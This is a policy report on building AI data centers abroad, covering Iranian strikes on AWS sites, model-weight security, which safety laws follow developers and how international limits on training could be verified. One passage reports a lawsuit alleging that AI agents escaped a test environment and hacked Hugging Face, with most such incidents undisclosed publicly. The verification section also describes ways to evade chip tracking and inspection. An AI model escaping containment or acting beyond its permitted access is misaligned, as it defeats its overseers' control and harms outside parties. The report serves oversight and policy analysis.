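On March 1, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. This was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS said on its status page that one of the impacts occurred at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time and that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

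Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment. Around 60 AWS services failed. The outages spread to banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that are supposed to keep working if another fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its UAE region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks hit several sites at once. An attacker who knows the sites' locations can do this, whereas fires and power cuts rarely affect more than one.

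Iran attacked again in the spring, hitting an Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain a day after its Revolutionary Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times reports that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target in the war.

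A ceasefire began on June 17 and collapsed after July 7, when Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces then hit a data center at Askar, Bahrain, on July 18 and 21 and another at Zallaq on July 24, according to a conflict monitor cited by ICT Business. Iranian state media said cruise missiles had destroyed an AWS site in retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. European satellite images confirm damage at both locations but not its extent (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). The July attacks seem to have caused no new outages because Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

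On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers permanently lost data in both countries (Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date.

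Just Security reported in July that satellite images suggested construction of Stargate UAE was going ahead despite the war. But OpenAI, the main tenant, may have become more hesitant. It had still not signed a lease in September, according to unnamed people quoted in MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

A drone attack can destroy model weights without giving the attacker a copy, and a developer with a backup elsewhere still has its model. The lasting loss for an AI company would be the chips and the months needed to replace them.

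### What each safeguard stops, and what it leaves

Companies already encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected part of the hardware. The chip first proves which software it is running, and the developer, who may be on another continent, releases the key only if it has approved that software. This keeps the weights from the machines' administrators, including local technicians.

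RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step to take, although it was not ready for production. Important gaps remained in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attacks. Physical attacks are the risk that a foreign site is most likely to add. *AI Security Priorities* treats hardware that better resists them as a research goal. Encryption also does not prevent the host from seizing the building or cutting off the power.

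Tamper evidence, such as seals and sensors, shows that someone has opened a machine. It may deter a technician who expects an inspection, and the owner will know to stop trusting that machine, but the weights may be gone by then. It also works only if the owner's inspectors can enter the data center. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for chips that resist intrusion as well as record it.

The SL5 draft proposes five levels of staff vetting, with interviews and close monitoring for the most trusted people. Even they could enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. These measures would make it harder for a spy to get hired and for one corrupt employee to act alone. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough without government help, even in the United States. Abroad, a company may have to check people whose records are in several other countries, and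 no background check protects an honest employee from pressure by the local government.

When an American company operates a data center abroad, the company managing the site and its customers is subject to American law. The extent of American control varies. The Askar site, for example, held AWS equipment, but the Bahraini telecommunications company Batelco ran it. Local police can enter a building regardless of who operates it, and an American company's name can attract attacks. Iran said it struck Amazon because the company supports the US military.

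Hardening a data center means protecting it from bombs and drones. The UAE is considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. For the most sensitive data, such as the military's, it may build inside mountains. These measures could stop a few drones, but Brookings doubts they would reliably withstand a long series of cheap drone swarms or attacks on the power supply outside the walls.

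The UAE plans to spread the later phases of the campus across the country. This would keep one attack from destroying everything, but it would also make theft harder to prevent. Each additional site needs its own guards and vetted staff, and under the SL5 draft, weights could move between buildings only slowly or on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this restriction might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

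The most reliable way for a developer to protect its most valuable weights is to keep them at home. It can train models and do research domestically, and run only older or less capable models in riskier countries. Thieves there would get something less valuable, and a host country that shut the site down would interrupt service to customers but not research. This matters more as developers use AI to automate their own research, because their most valuable models may then be ones they have not released. However, the policy leaves foreign customers without the best models, and it requires enough domestic capacity for training and research inference. If opposition blocked that capacity, this would be the first safeguard developers gave up.

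### The security terms for Gulf sites

The terms for Gulf sites are public only in outline. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Since July 2026, the exempted buyers have been able to get chips without the security conditions of the earlier licenses.

Just Security found no sign that the UAE made new security commitments in exchange for that change. It warns that model weights in the Gulf may become harder to protect because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. The US government can still impose conditions on Saudi buyers.

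None of the public terms sets a RAND security level for model weights. The level at a UAE site therefore depends mainly on the developer's and operator's choices, which are also largely private.

### The same training run in Texas, Norway and Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American developer wants to train a frontier model for 90 days in Texas, Norway or Abu Dhabi, and would use the same number of chips, the same software and its own managers in any of them. The table compares the threats in each location. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured these risks.

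| Threat | Texas | Norway | Abu Dhabi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking over networks | Serious | Same | Same |
| Theft by the developer's own researchers | Serious | Same | Same |
| Local staff and contractors | Private vetting, with the FBI nearby | Somewhat harder to vet from the US | Hardest to vet, because most workers come from other countries |
| Government orders | US only | US and a NATO ally | US and the UAE |
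| Foreign leverage | None | Small for one site | Larger, especially on a 5 GW campus |
| Attack in a war | Unlikely | Unlikely, though Norway borders Russia | Iran has already threatened the campus |

Norway is similar to Texas on most of these threats. Its government could make demands of its own, but the company could expect to contest them in independent courts. Saboteurs could cut power lines or undersea cables. A long power outage would stop a training run, but losing a cable would do it little harm.

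Abu Dhabi differs most in who controls the campus's surroundings. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, also controls G42, the company leading the campus, so the developer's business partner and the host's security establishment answer to the same person. The developer would therefore be relying on the host's restraint in a way that it would not in Norway. That does not mean the UAE would steal model weights, and the country would risk its supply of chips if it were caught.

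If a strike destroyed the site on day 60, the developer would lose 60 days of computing unless it had a copy elsewhere. With a daily copy at home, it would lose a day at most, though it would still need to find other chips to finish the run. But sending 2 terabytes home every day takes an average of 23 megabytes per second, far above the 1-megabyte cap in the earlier example. Raising the cap to that rate would also let a thief on the network copy the weights in a day. Carrying encrypted drives home would avoid raising the cap, but the staff would have to guard the drives too.

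How much the choice of country adds to the risk of theft depends on how good the developer's security is otherwise. If the threats are independent,

**chance of theft = 1 − (1 − chance from threats found anywhere) × (1 − chance from local threats)**

Suppose, for illustration, that local threats have a 2 percent chance of succeeding in Texas, 3 percent in Norway and 10 percent in Abu Dhabi.

| Chance from threats found anywhere | Texas | Norway | Abu Dhabi |
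| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 21.6% | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| 2 percent | 4.0% | 4.9% | 11.8% |

A data center in Abu Dhabi is about 1.3 times as risky as one in Texas if both have weak network security, and three times as risky if both have strong network security, because local threats then make up most of the remaining risk. Companies that had not reached SL3 in 2025 were probably closer to the weak-security case, where improving network security would reduce risk more than choosing a safer country.

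The second row matters more for sites that developers are choosing now. On the Carnegie timeline, a UAE project approved in December 2026 would open around October 2028, about when the SL5 task force hopes companies will be able to defend their networks against the most capable states.

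## Which AI safety rules depend on where a model is trained

The warning about moving compute abroad is based on the assumption that foreign hosts oversee AI less well than the United States does. That depends partly on what triggers each rule. Rules based on who developed a model or where the developer sells it still apply when the chips move abroad, but rules based on a data center's location don't apply to a developer that builds elsewhere.

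### Laws that follow the developer or the market

The main laws written specifically for frontier models do not depend on where the chips are.

| Law | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model, or starting to | In force since January 2026 |
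| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | In force from January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The strictest duties apply to models that could pose systemic risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". A company that trains such a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Paris therefore has to secure the data center in Abu Dhabi. The European Commission can demand documents and test the model, but its officials have no right to enter the data center.

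A model trained in Finland is not subject to these duties if the developer never offers or uses it in the EU. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company's most capable unreleased model may therefore fall outside the Act whether the chips are in Finland or Abu Dhabi.

SB 53 applies to developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use, so SB 53 covers some unreleased models that the EU Act may not.

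New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If New Yorkers can use a model trained in Abu Dhabi, the developer has deployed it in New York and the law applies. A developer that moved training out of New York would escape the law only if it also kept the finished model out of the state, which few leading developers would want to do.

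Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

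These state laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. None of the three laws in the table requires a government inspector in the data center or official permission to start a training run. They are therefore weaker than many safety advocates would like, but moving training abroad also removes little of what they require.

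Courts and Congress threaten the state laws more than relocation does. The US Constitution limits how far a state can burden business in other states. The investment firm a16z, which has stakes in many AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that recent state proposals are open to legal challenge because they impose large costs outside the state. MultiState thinks New York's location clause could help the RAISE Act survive such a challenge, while California's law has no location clause.

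In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Such a federal law could apply to an American developer wherever it trained its models.

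### Which developers these laws miss

The laws still apply to American developers that train models abroad, because those companies want customers in California, New York and Europe. But chips meant for a blocked site in Virginia could go instead to an Emirati company that sells only in the Gulf. If that company trained a frontier model on them, neither the EU Act nor the RAISE Act would apply, and California would struggle to enforce SB 53 because the company does no business there.

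Opposition to American data centers could therefore weaken safety rules more by shifting chips to foreign developers than by making OpenAI or Google build abroad. But a foreign developer would need a great many chips, as well as researchers who can train a frontier model, and it would struggle to recover the cost if it sold only in the Gulf.

Court orders can also bind a company when it operates abroad. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is suing under general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and is seeking binding orders to change how the company works. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators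 about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

If Bonta wins, the court could order OpenAI to change its testing in other countries too, because it has authority over the company itself. Investigators could also demand records that OpenAI keeps abroad. But if OpenAI had run the tests in Abu Dhabi, investigators would have needed Emirati help to seize a server or compel a local technician to testify.

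### What a developer leaves behind

Most rules that depend on a data center's location protect the people who live near it. Officials review the turbines before issuing an air permit and the cooling system before approving a water supply. They don't assess whether the model being trained could help someone build a weapon, so a developer that moves abroad to avoid these permits may pollute more but doesn't avoid any test of the model's safety.

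Labor law matters more to AI safety, because regulators often depend on employees to tell them what companies leave out of their reports. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and it put these protections in California's Labor Code (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). California courts generally presume that the state's labor laws do not cover work done elsewhere. A safety researcher in San Francisco keeps the protection when the company trains a model abroad, but a technician at the foreign site or in Texas probably doesn't have it.

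If training moved abroad, the US government's largest loss would be direct access to the data center. It could order an American company to stop a training run that went dangerously wrong, but it would need the host country's help if the company refused or had lost control of the site. Texas would lose its grid operator's authority, under a 2025 state law, to make large new data centers cut their electricity use when power runs short.

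The US government has so far made little use of its access to domestic data centers to oversee AI training, so if training moved abroad, it would mainly lose the option to do so later. That option could quickly become valuable if Congress decided that inspectors should visit frontier training sites.

### How four hosts compare

The table compares four possible hosts on rules and powers that depend on where the data center is. The entries are simplified, especially those on courts and whistleblowers, where practice can differ from the law.

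| | Texas | Finland | UAE | Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and water reporting | Mainly to utilities and the grid operator | Annual reports to an EU database | Little public reporting | No reporting rules on electricity use or water efficiency in 2025 |
| Whistleblowers at the site | Weak protection for private employees | Strong protection under EU law | Weak protection, and most workers are expatriates | Limited protection |
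| Courts as a check on government | Strong | Strong | Weak | In dispute since voters began electing judges in 2025 |
| Entry by US agents | With an American warrant | With Finland's help | With the UAE's help | With Mexico's help |

**Texas**, the American site in this comparison, does not set a high standard for oversight. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. Texas has a strong court system, and federal agents can easily reach its data centers, but its other rules give regulators little insight into what happens inside them.

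Moving a data center from Texas to Finland would probably increase oversight of the site. EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, although the public mostly sees totals, not figures for each site. EU law also protects workers, including contractors, who report violations of the AI Act. The US government would lose direct access to the building, but it could expect help from a NATO ally with independent courts.

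**The UAE.** The Emirati government has plenty of power over data centers but lacks independent oversight of how it uses that power. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) describes a national AI charter that sets out twelve priorities, including safety and human oversight, but is not binding. Dubai's rules on medical AI and self-driving cars are binding but do not apply in its free zones, which have their own business rules. Ray and colleagues also cite an index that puts the UAE in its fourth tier, partly because independent oversight is weak.

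In Abu Dhabi, where Stargate UAE is going up, the regulator for AI is a council of government and industry leaders. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, is its chairman. The council could move fast in an emergency, but it would have a conflict of interest if the danger came from a G42 project. Expatriates make up 89 percent of the population, and many could lose their right to stay if they lost their jobs, which gives a worried technician a strong reason to keep quiet. (Google funded the study by Ray and colleagues, which on the whole rates the UAE highly.)

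**Mexico.** Mexico's reporting gap covers electricity use, emissions, and efficiency in using power and water, according to a 2025 International Energy Agency report cited by The New Republic. Outsiders can judge how much computing a data center does by estimating its electricity use, so this gap affects AI oversight as well as the environment. Responsibility is also harder to assign when an American company rents space in someone else's data center, because the building's owner handles complaints about water, power and land.

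A developing country can regulate data center buildings strictly, as Malaysia has. Johor has turned down many applications and limited water use, and its officials may examine a new data center's cooling more closely than a Texas county could. But those controls cover resources, and Malaysia learns little from them about what a tenant trains there.

Moving training from Texas to the UAE therefore weakens oversight in the sense that fewer independent people can find out what is happening and report it, but moving it to Finland does not. In all these cases, an American developer with customers in Europe and New York remains subject to the main laws on frontier models.

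### What a host can demand of a developer

A host state can do more than enforce its existing rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that governments can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has already spent heavily in their territory than with one that serves them from another continent. A host can tax the operator, make it work with local partners and require it to keep certain data in the country. The researchers expect hosts to gain a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass, what values it reflects and how people may use it.

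A government could use this power to make AI safer, for example by requiring outside tests before a large training run. It could also require a company to use its model for surveillance or to censor the model's answers. So far, none of the four hosts in the table appears to require government approval before a company trains a frontier model.

The host country's power has limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that hosting a data center does not automatically give a country control of the models trained there, and that a model running on local chips becomes outdated without updates from its developer. The host also depends on foreign companies for new chips, and a developer could send the next generation to another country if the host made unreasonable demands.

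They nevertheless think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could give a country influence like a major oil exporter's, if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 GW by 2030. If the total were 100 GW, the planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi would give the UAE 5 percent. An oil exporter that cuts production can sell the oil later, but a country that shuts off a data center loses that computing time for good and scares away future tenants. The threat would therefore be most useful in a short crisis.

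### Carnegie's case for spreading compute among democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with other democracies so that companies build most of the world's AI data centers in those countries. They propose a loose network, without a formal organization or full agreement on AI policy. Members would speed up permits and grid connections and make it easier for one another's companies to invest. They would adopt common rules on transparency, incident reporting and outside testing, and could recognize one another's safety tests. The United States could also give members better access to advanced chips in return for shared standards, including on data center security.

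Part of their argument is about capacity. The United States may run short of power and of communities willing to host data centers, and the Gulf is too small to make up the difference. In 2023 the Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun.

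They also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause an AI catastrophe, because officials there hide bad news and suppress dissent, as they did before the Chernobyl disaster. If democracies have a clear lead, they will feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. The argument about secrecy and dissent is strongest for countries that develop their own models. An American company that trains in the Gulf keeps its own managers and safety staff, though it relies on local workers who may be afraid to speak up.

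The coalition would help with oversight only if its members agreed on rules. India is a democracy and a strong candidate to host data centers, but a developer can't infer from this how closely India would supervise a training run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn against regulation that reaches into other countries and is costly to comply with. But that reach is why the EU AI Act covers training in Abu Dhabi. If governments gave up such laws before agreeing on common ones, developers could avoid more oversight by moving abroad.

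Many democracies build slowly. The same data center takes about 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States. The EU announced a plan for up to five very large AI data centers and had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building any of them. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Finland and Canada build faster, so a coalition could start there, but they cannot host everything.

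Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope that spreading data centers across many countries will ease local opposition, because no country's citizens will feel they carry the whole burden. This is plausible because opposition in Dublin and Johor grew as data centers became concentrated there. But residents care about what companies build near them, and building in Finland does little for a Virginia town that already has too many data centers. Spreading projects too thinly would also make it harder to assemble enough chips for the largest training runs.

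**Doubts about the United States.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries about American reliability understandable. The Biden administration's chip rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, in the tier with caps. The Trump administration dropped the caps, but Trump later threatened a tax aimed at projects like the one in Finland. An ally could spend years clearing land and expanding its grid for American companies, only to find that U.S. policy has changed.

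Some countries are looking for alternatives. France and the UAE are planning a data center venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for cooperation among middle powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue, however, that American technology and capital remain indispensable. That gives allies a reason to accept American data centers, but it also explains why they want guarantees. An agreement specifying when Washington could cut off chips or tax a project would address their concern better than another promise of partnership.

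## Verifying international agreements when compute is spread across countries

The laws on frontier models depend mostly on developers' reports about themselves, which the United States and China would be unlikely to accept from each other. If the two countries ever agreed to limit large training runs, they would need an international agency or each other's inspectors to check compliance. No such agreement exists, but researchers have been working for several years on how to verify one.

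Most proposed agreements would cap the number of operations in a training run, the same measure that the EU and California use to decide which models get the strictest rules. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a cap an imprecise way to reduce risk, because some large runs may be safe, and inference and later rounds of training can also be dangerous. They use the cap partly because the same checks would work for many other rules.

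### What a verifier has to do

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how those weights were produced, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

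*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes Shavit's plan as high-level, and later researchers have worked on its parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the verifier's job into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored data centers, finding existing undeclared chips, and checking that declared chips are not used to break the rules. All three have to work, because even if inspectors watch every declared site closely, a developer can still cheat by training at an undeclared one.

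Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the methods are technically feasible. They leave out law and sovereignty, the issues that moving compute abroad affects most.

| Method | Status in 2026 | What it needs from the host state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Partial sales and export records, no international registry | Access to local companies' records |
| Location checks built into chips | Prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | Little, though the host could block the signals |
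| Satellite images | In use | Nothing |
| Electricity records | Utilities have them, but no AI verifier has a right to them | Cooperation from utilities |
| Records of workloads | Experiments and designs | Permission to copy the records or check them on site |
| On-site inspection | In use for export controls, not for limits on training | Entry to the building |

### Tracking the chips

Seven of the eight proposals include a full registry, which would list every advanced AI chip with its owner and location. Such a registry is feasible because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

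Existing records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips like Nvidia's H100 would draw about 1 GW, as much as the largest cluster of early 2026, though hiding them all in one place would be very hard.

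Moving a data center abroad makes its chips easier to enter in a registry but can make them harder to track afterward. Exporting chips creates a filing, while selling them to a site in Texas does not. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it still has. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may be impractical unless its government cooperates, because the verifier needs the company's records and perhaps a visit. If the compute were spread across ten countries, the verifier would need the cooperation of ten governments.

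Location checks could fill part of this gap. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × response time in milliseconds**

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, and a server in Singapore times their replies. A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. Mainland China is over 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

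Real networks are slower than this, and a verifier that allowed for ordinary delays might accept a reply that takes 30 milliseconds. A smuggler with a fast private line could then pass the check from China. Placing more servers close to the declared sites would allow stricter time limits. An attacker could also take over one of the servers and fake its measurements. The method works only when the chips are running and connected, so it misses chips that disappear on the way to the data center.

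Engineers have tested a basic version of chip tracking on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

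Moving compute abroad weakens location checks less than it weakens a registry, because a chip can respond to a check from any country without anyone entering the building. A host country could order the operator to block the messages, but the verifier would notice that the replies had stopped. The bigger obstacle to an international agreement is that the parties must trust whoever runs the servers. Nvidia runs the servers for its version, and China would probably not trust an American company to report where American chips are.

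### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector does not need to look at every chip. Take a shipment of 35,000, the number that the Commerce Department authorized for each of two Gulf companies in November 2025, and suppose that the buyer has secretly diverted 5 percent of them, or 1,750 chips. The inspector picks 90 serial numbers at random from the shipping list and asks to see those chips. Each one has a 95 percent chance of being there, so

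**chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.95^90 = 99 percent**

This calculation assumes that the shipping list is complete and that the inspector, not the owner, chooses which chips to inspect. It also assumes that the owner has too little time to bring diverted chips back and that the inspector can recognize a fake.

Inspectors cannot assume that the servers they are shown are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already smuggled to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment runs and, ideally, have each chip prove its identity with its secret key.

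The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing. The size of the shipment hardly matters, so 90 checks would work almost as well for 350,000 chips.

| Share diverted | Chips missing | Chance that 90 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 1,750 | 99 percent | 90 |
| 1 percent | 350 | 60 percent | About 460 |
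| 0.1 percent | 35 | 9 percent | About 4,300 |

A small sample will usually miss a small diversion of chips. If one buyer diverts 35 chips, this matters little, because 35 are far too few to train a frontier model. But many buyers could each divert a few chips to the same place.

Suppose the 35,000 chips are spread over five countries, with 7,000 in each. If all five admit the inspector, 90 random checks from the combined list still have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, even if every missing chip was supposed to be in the same country. Working across borders does add travel and paperwork.

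If one country refuses access, an inspector's chance of detecting missing chips depends on where those chips should have been. If the buyer took them equally from all five countries, an inspector making 90 checks in the other four will still almost certainly find a chip missing. If the buyer took them all from the country that refuses, the inspector will find nothing wrong, even after checking all 28,000 chips in the other four. A buyer planning to divert chips would presumably take them from the country inspectors cannot enter. The verifier therefore has to treat all 7,000 chips there as possibly missing, enough for a site of about 20 megawatts, even though the buyer took only a quarter of them.

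Chips can be checked without entering the data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace chips that fail, so sending a few more should not disrupt them much. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls. Video inspections cost less than visits, but an operator might fake the video with AI, so the inspector has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. Location checks could show that most of the 7,000 chips were still in the country, but not what they were being used for.

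Refusing an inspection should have consequences. Where the United States requires an export license, as in Saudi Arabia, it can make inspection a condition of the license and withhold the next shipment if the buyer refuses. It can't do this with most buyers in Finland or Malaysia, or with the exempted companies in the UAE.

### Finding undeclared data centers

Satellite surveillance is the verification method least affected by relocation, because a satellite can photograph a site in any country without permission. The main sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would be unusual on such a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

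Smaller data centers are much harder to spot. The cooling units on a data center with 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the owners of the data centers in the test were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner disguises the cooling.

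Whether a 10-megawatt site could break an agreement depends on the limit:

**training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved)**

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 of them take about 3 days to perform 10^24 operations, 29 days for 10^25, and 8 years for 10^27. Each of the four proposals that specify a ban sets it at one of these three levels. Satellites would therefore be enough to enforce the highest limit for now, but not the lower two. Dangerous training runs will become easier to hide as newer chips perform more operations per megawatt and better training methods need fewer operations for the same result.

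Most of the American projects that might move abroad are far above 10 megawatts, and a gigawatt campus is as visible in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. Verification could become harder if opposition to large data centers led developers to split their chips among many small sites, but they could do this inside the United States too.

Electricity records can help where images are ambiguous, because data centers use nearly the same amount of power day and night. Some factories, refrigerated warehouses and Bitcoin mines do too, so the records only narrow the search. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation. In a foreign country that may mean asking a state-owned company whose government wants the data center to succeed. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records at all, though its turbines and gas pipeline are visible from above.

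Five of the eight proposals also rely on whistleblowers, who can reveal a small or disguised site that no satellite would find. Moving data centers abroad could make whistleblowing less likely, because a technician in the UAE risks much more by speaking up than one in Finland.

Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the nuclear facilities that countries had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. That failure showed inspectors how much undeclared sites matter, and the agency now examines a wide range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. An AI verifier that followed this example would have to study every country able to host a large cluster, and the number of such countries grows as the industry spreads.

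### Checking what the chips are doing

A satellite image shows that a data center exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. The verifier needs records of the data center's computations to determine that.

In one approach, the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier picks a short stretch, repeats it, and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. Baker and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated such a protocol in experiments in 2023. Checking short stretches takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it cannot reveal a second run left out of the records. Shavit's snapshots address this problem, because weights that belong to no declared run would show that the records were incomplete.

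Other designs collect evidence from outside the chips, so that the verifier does not have to trust the processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world. Others could then compare this raw evidence with the owner's account of how the cluster was used. The design would not help find undeclared clusters. Another proposal would put chips in tamper-resistant enclosures with monitors on their network cables. These methods are much less mature than satellite images or visits, and no government uses them to enforce a limit on training.

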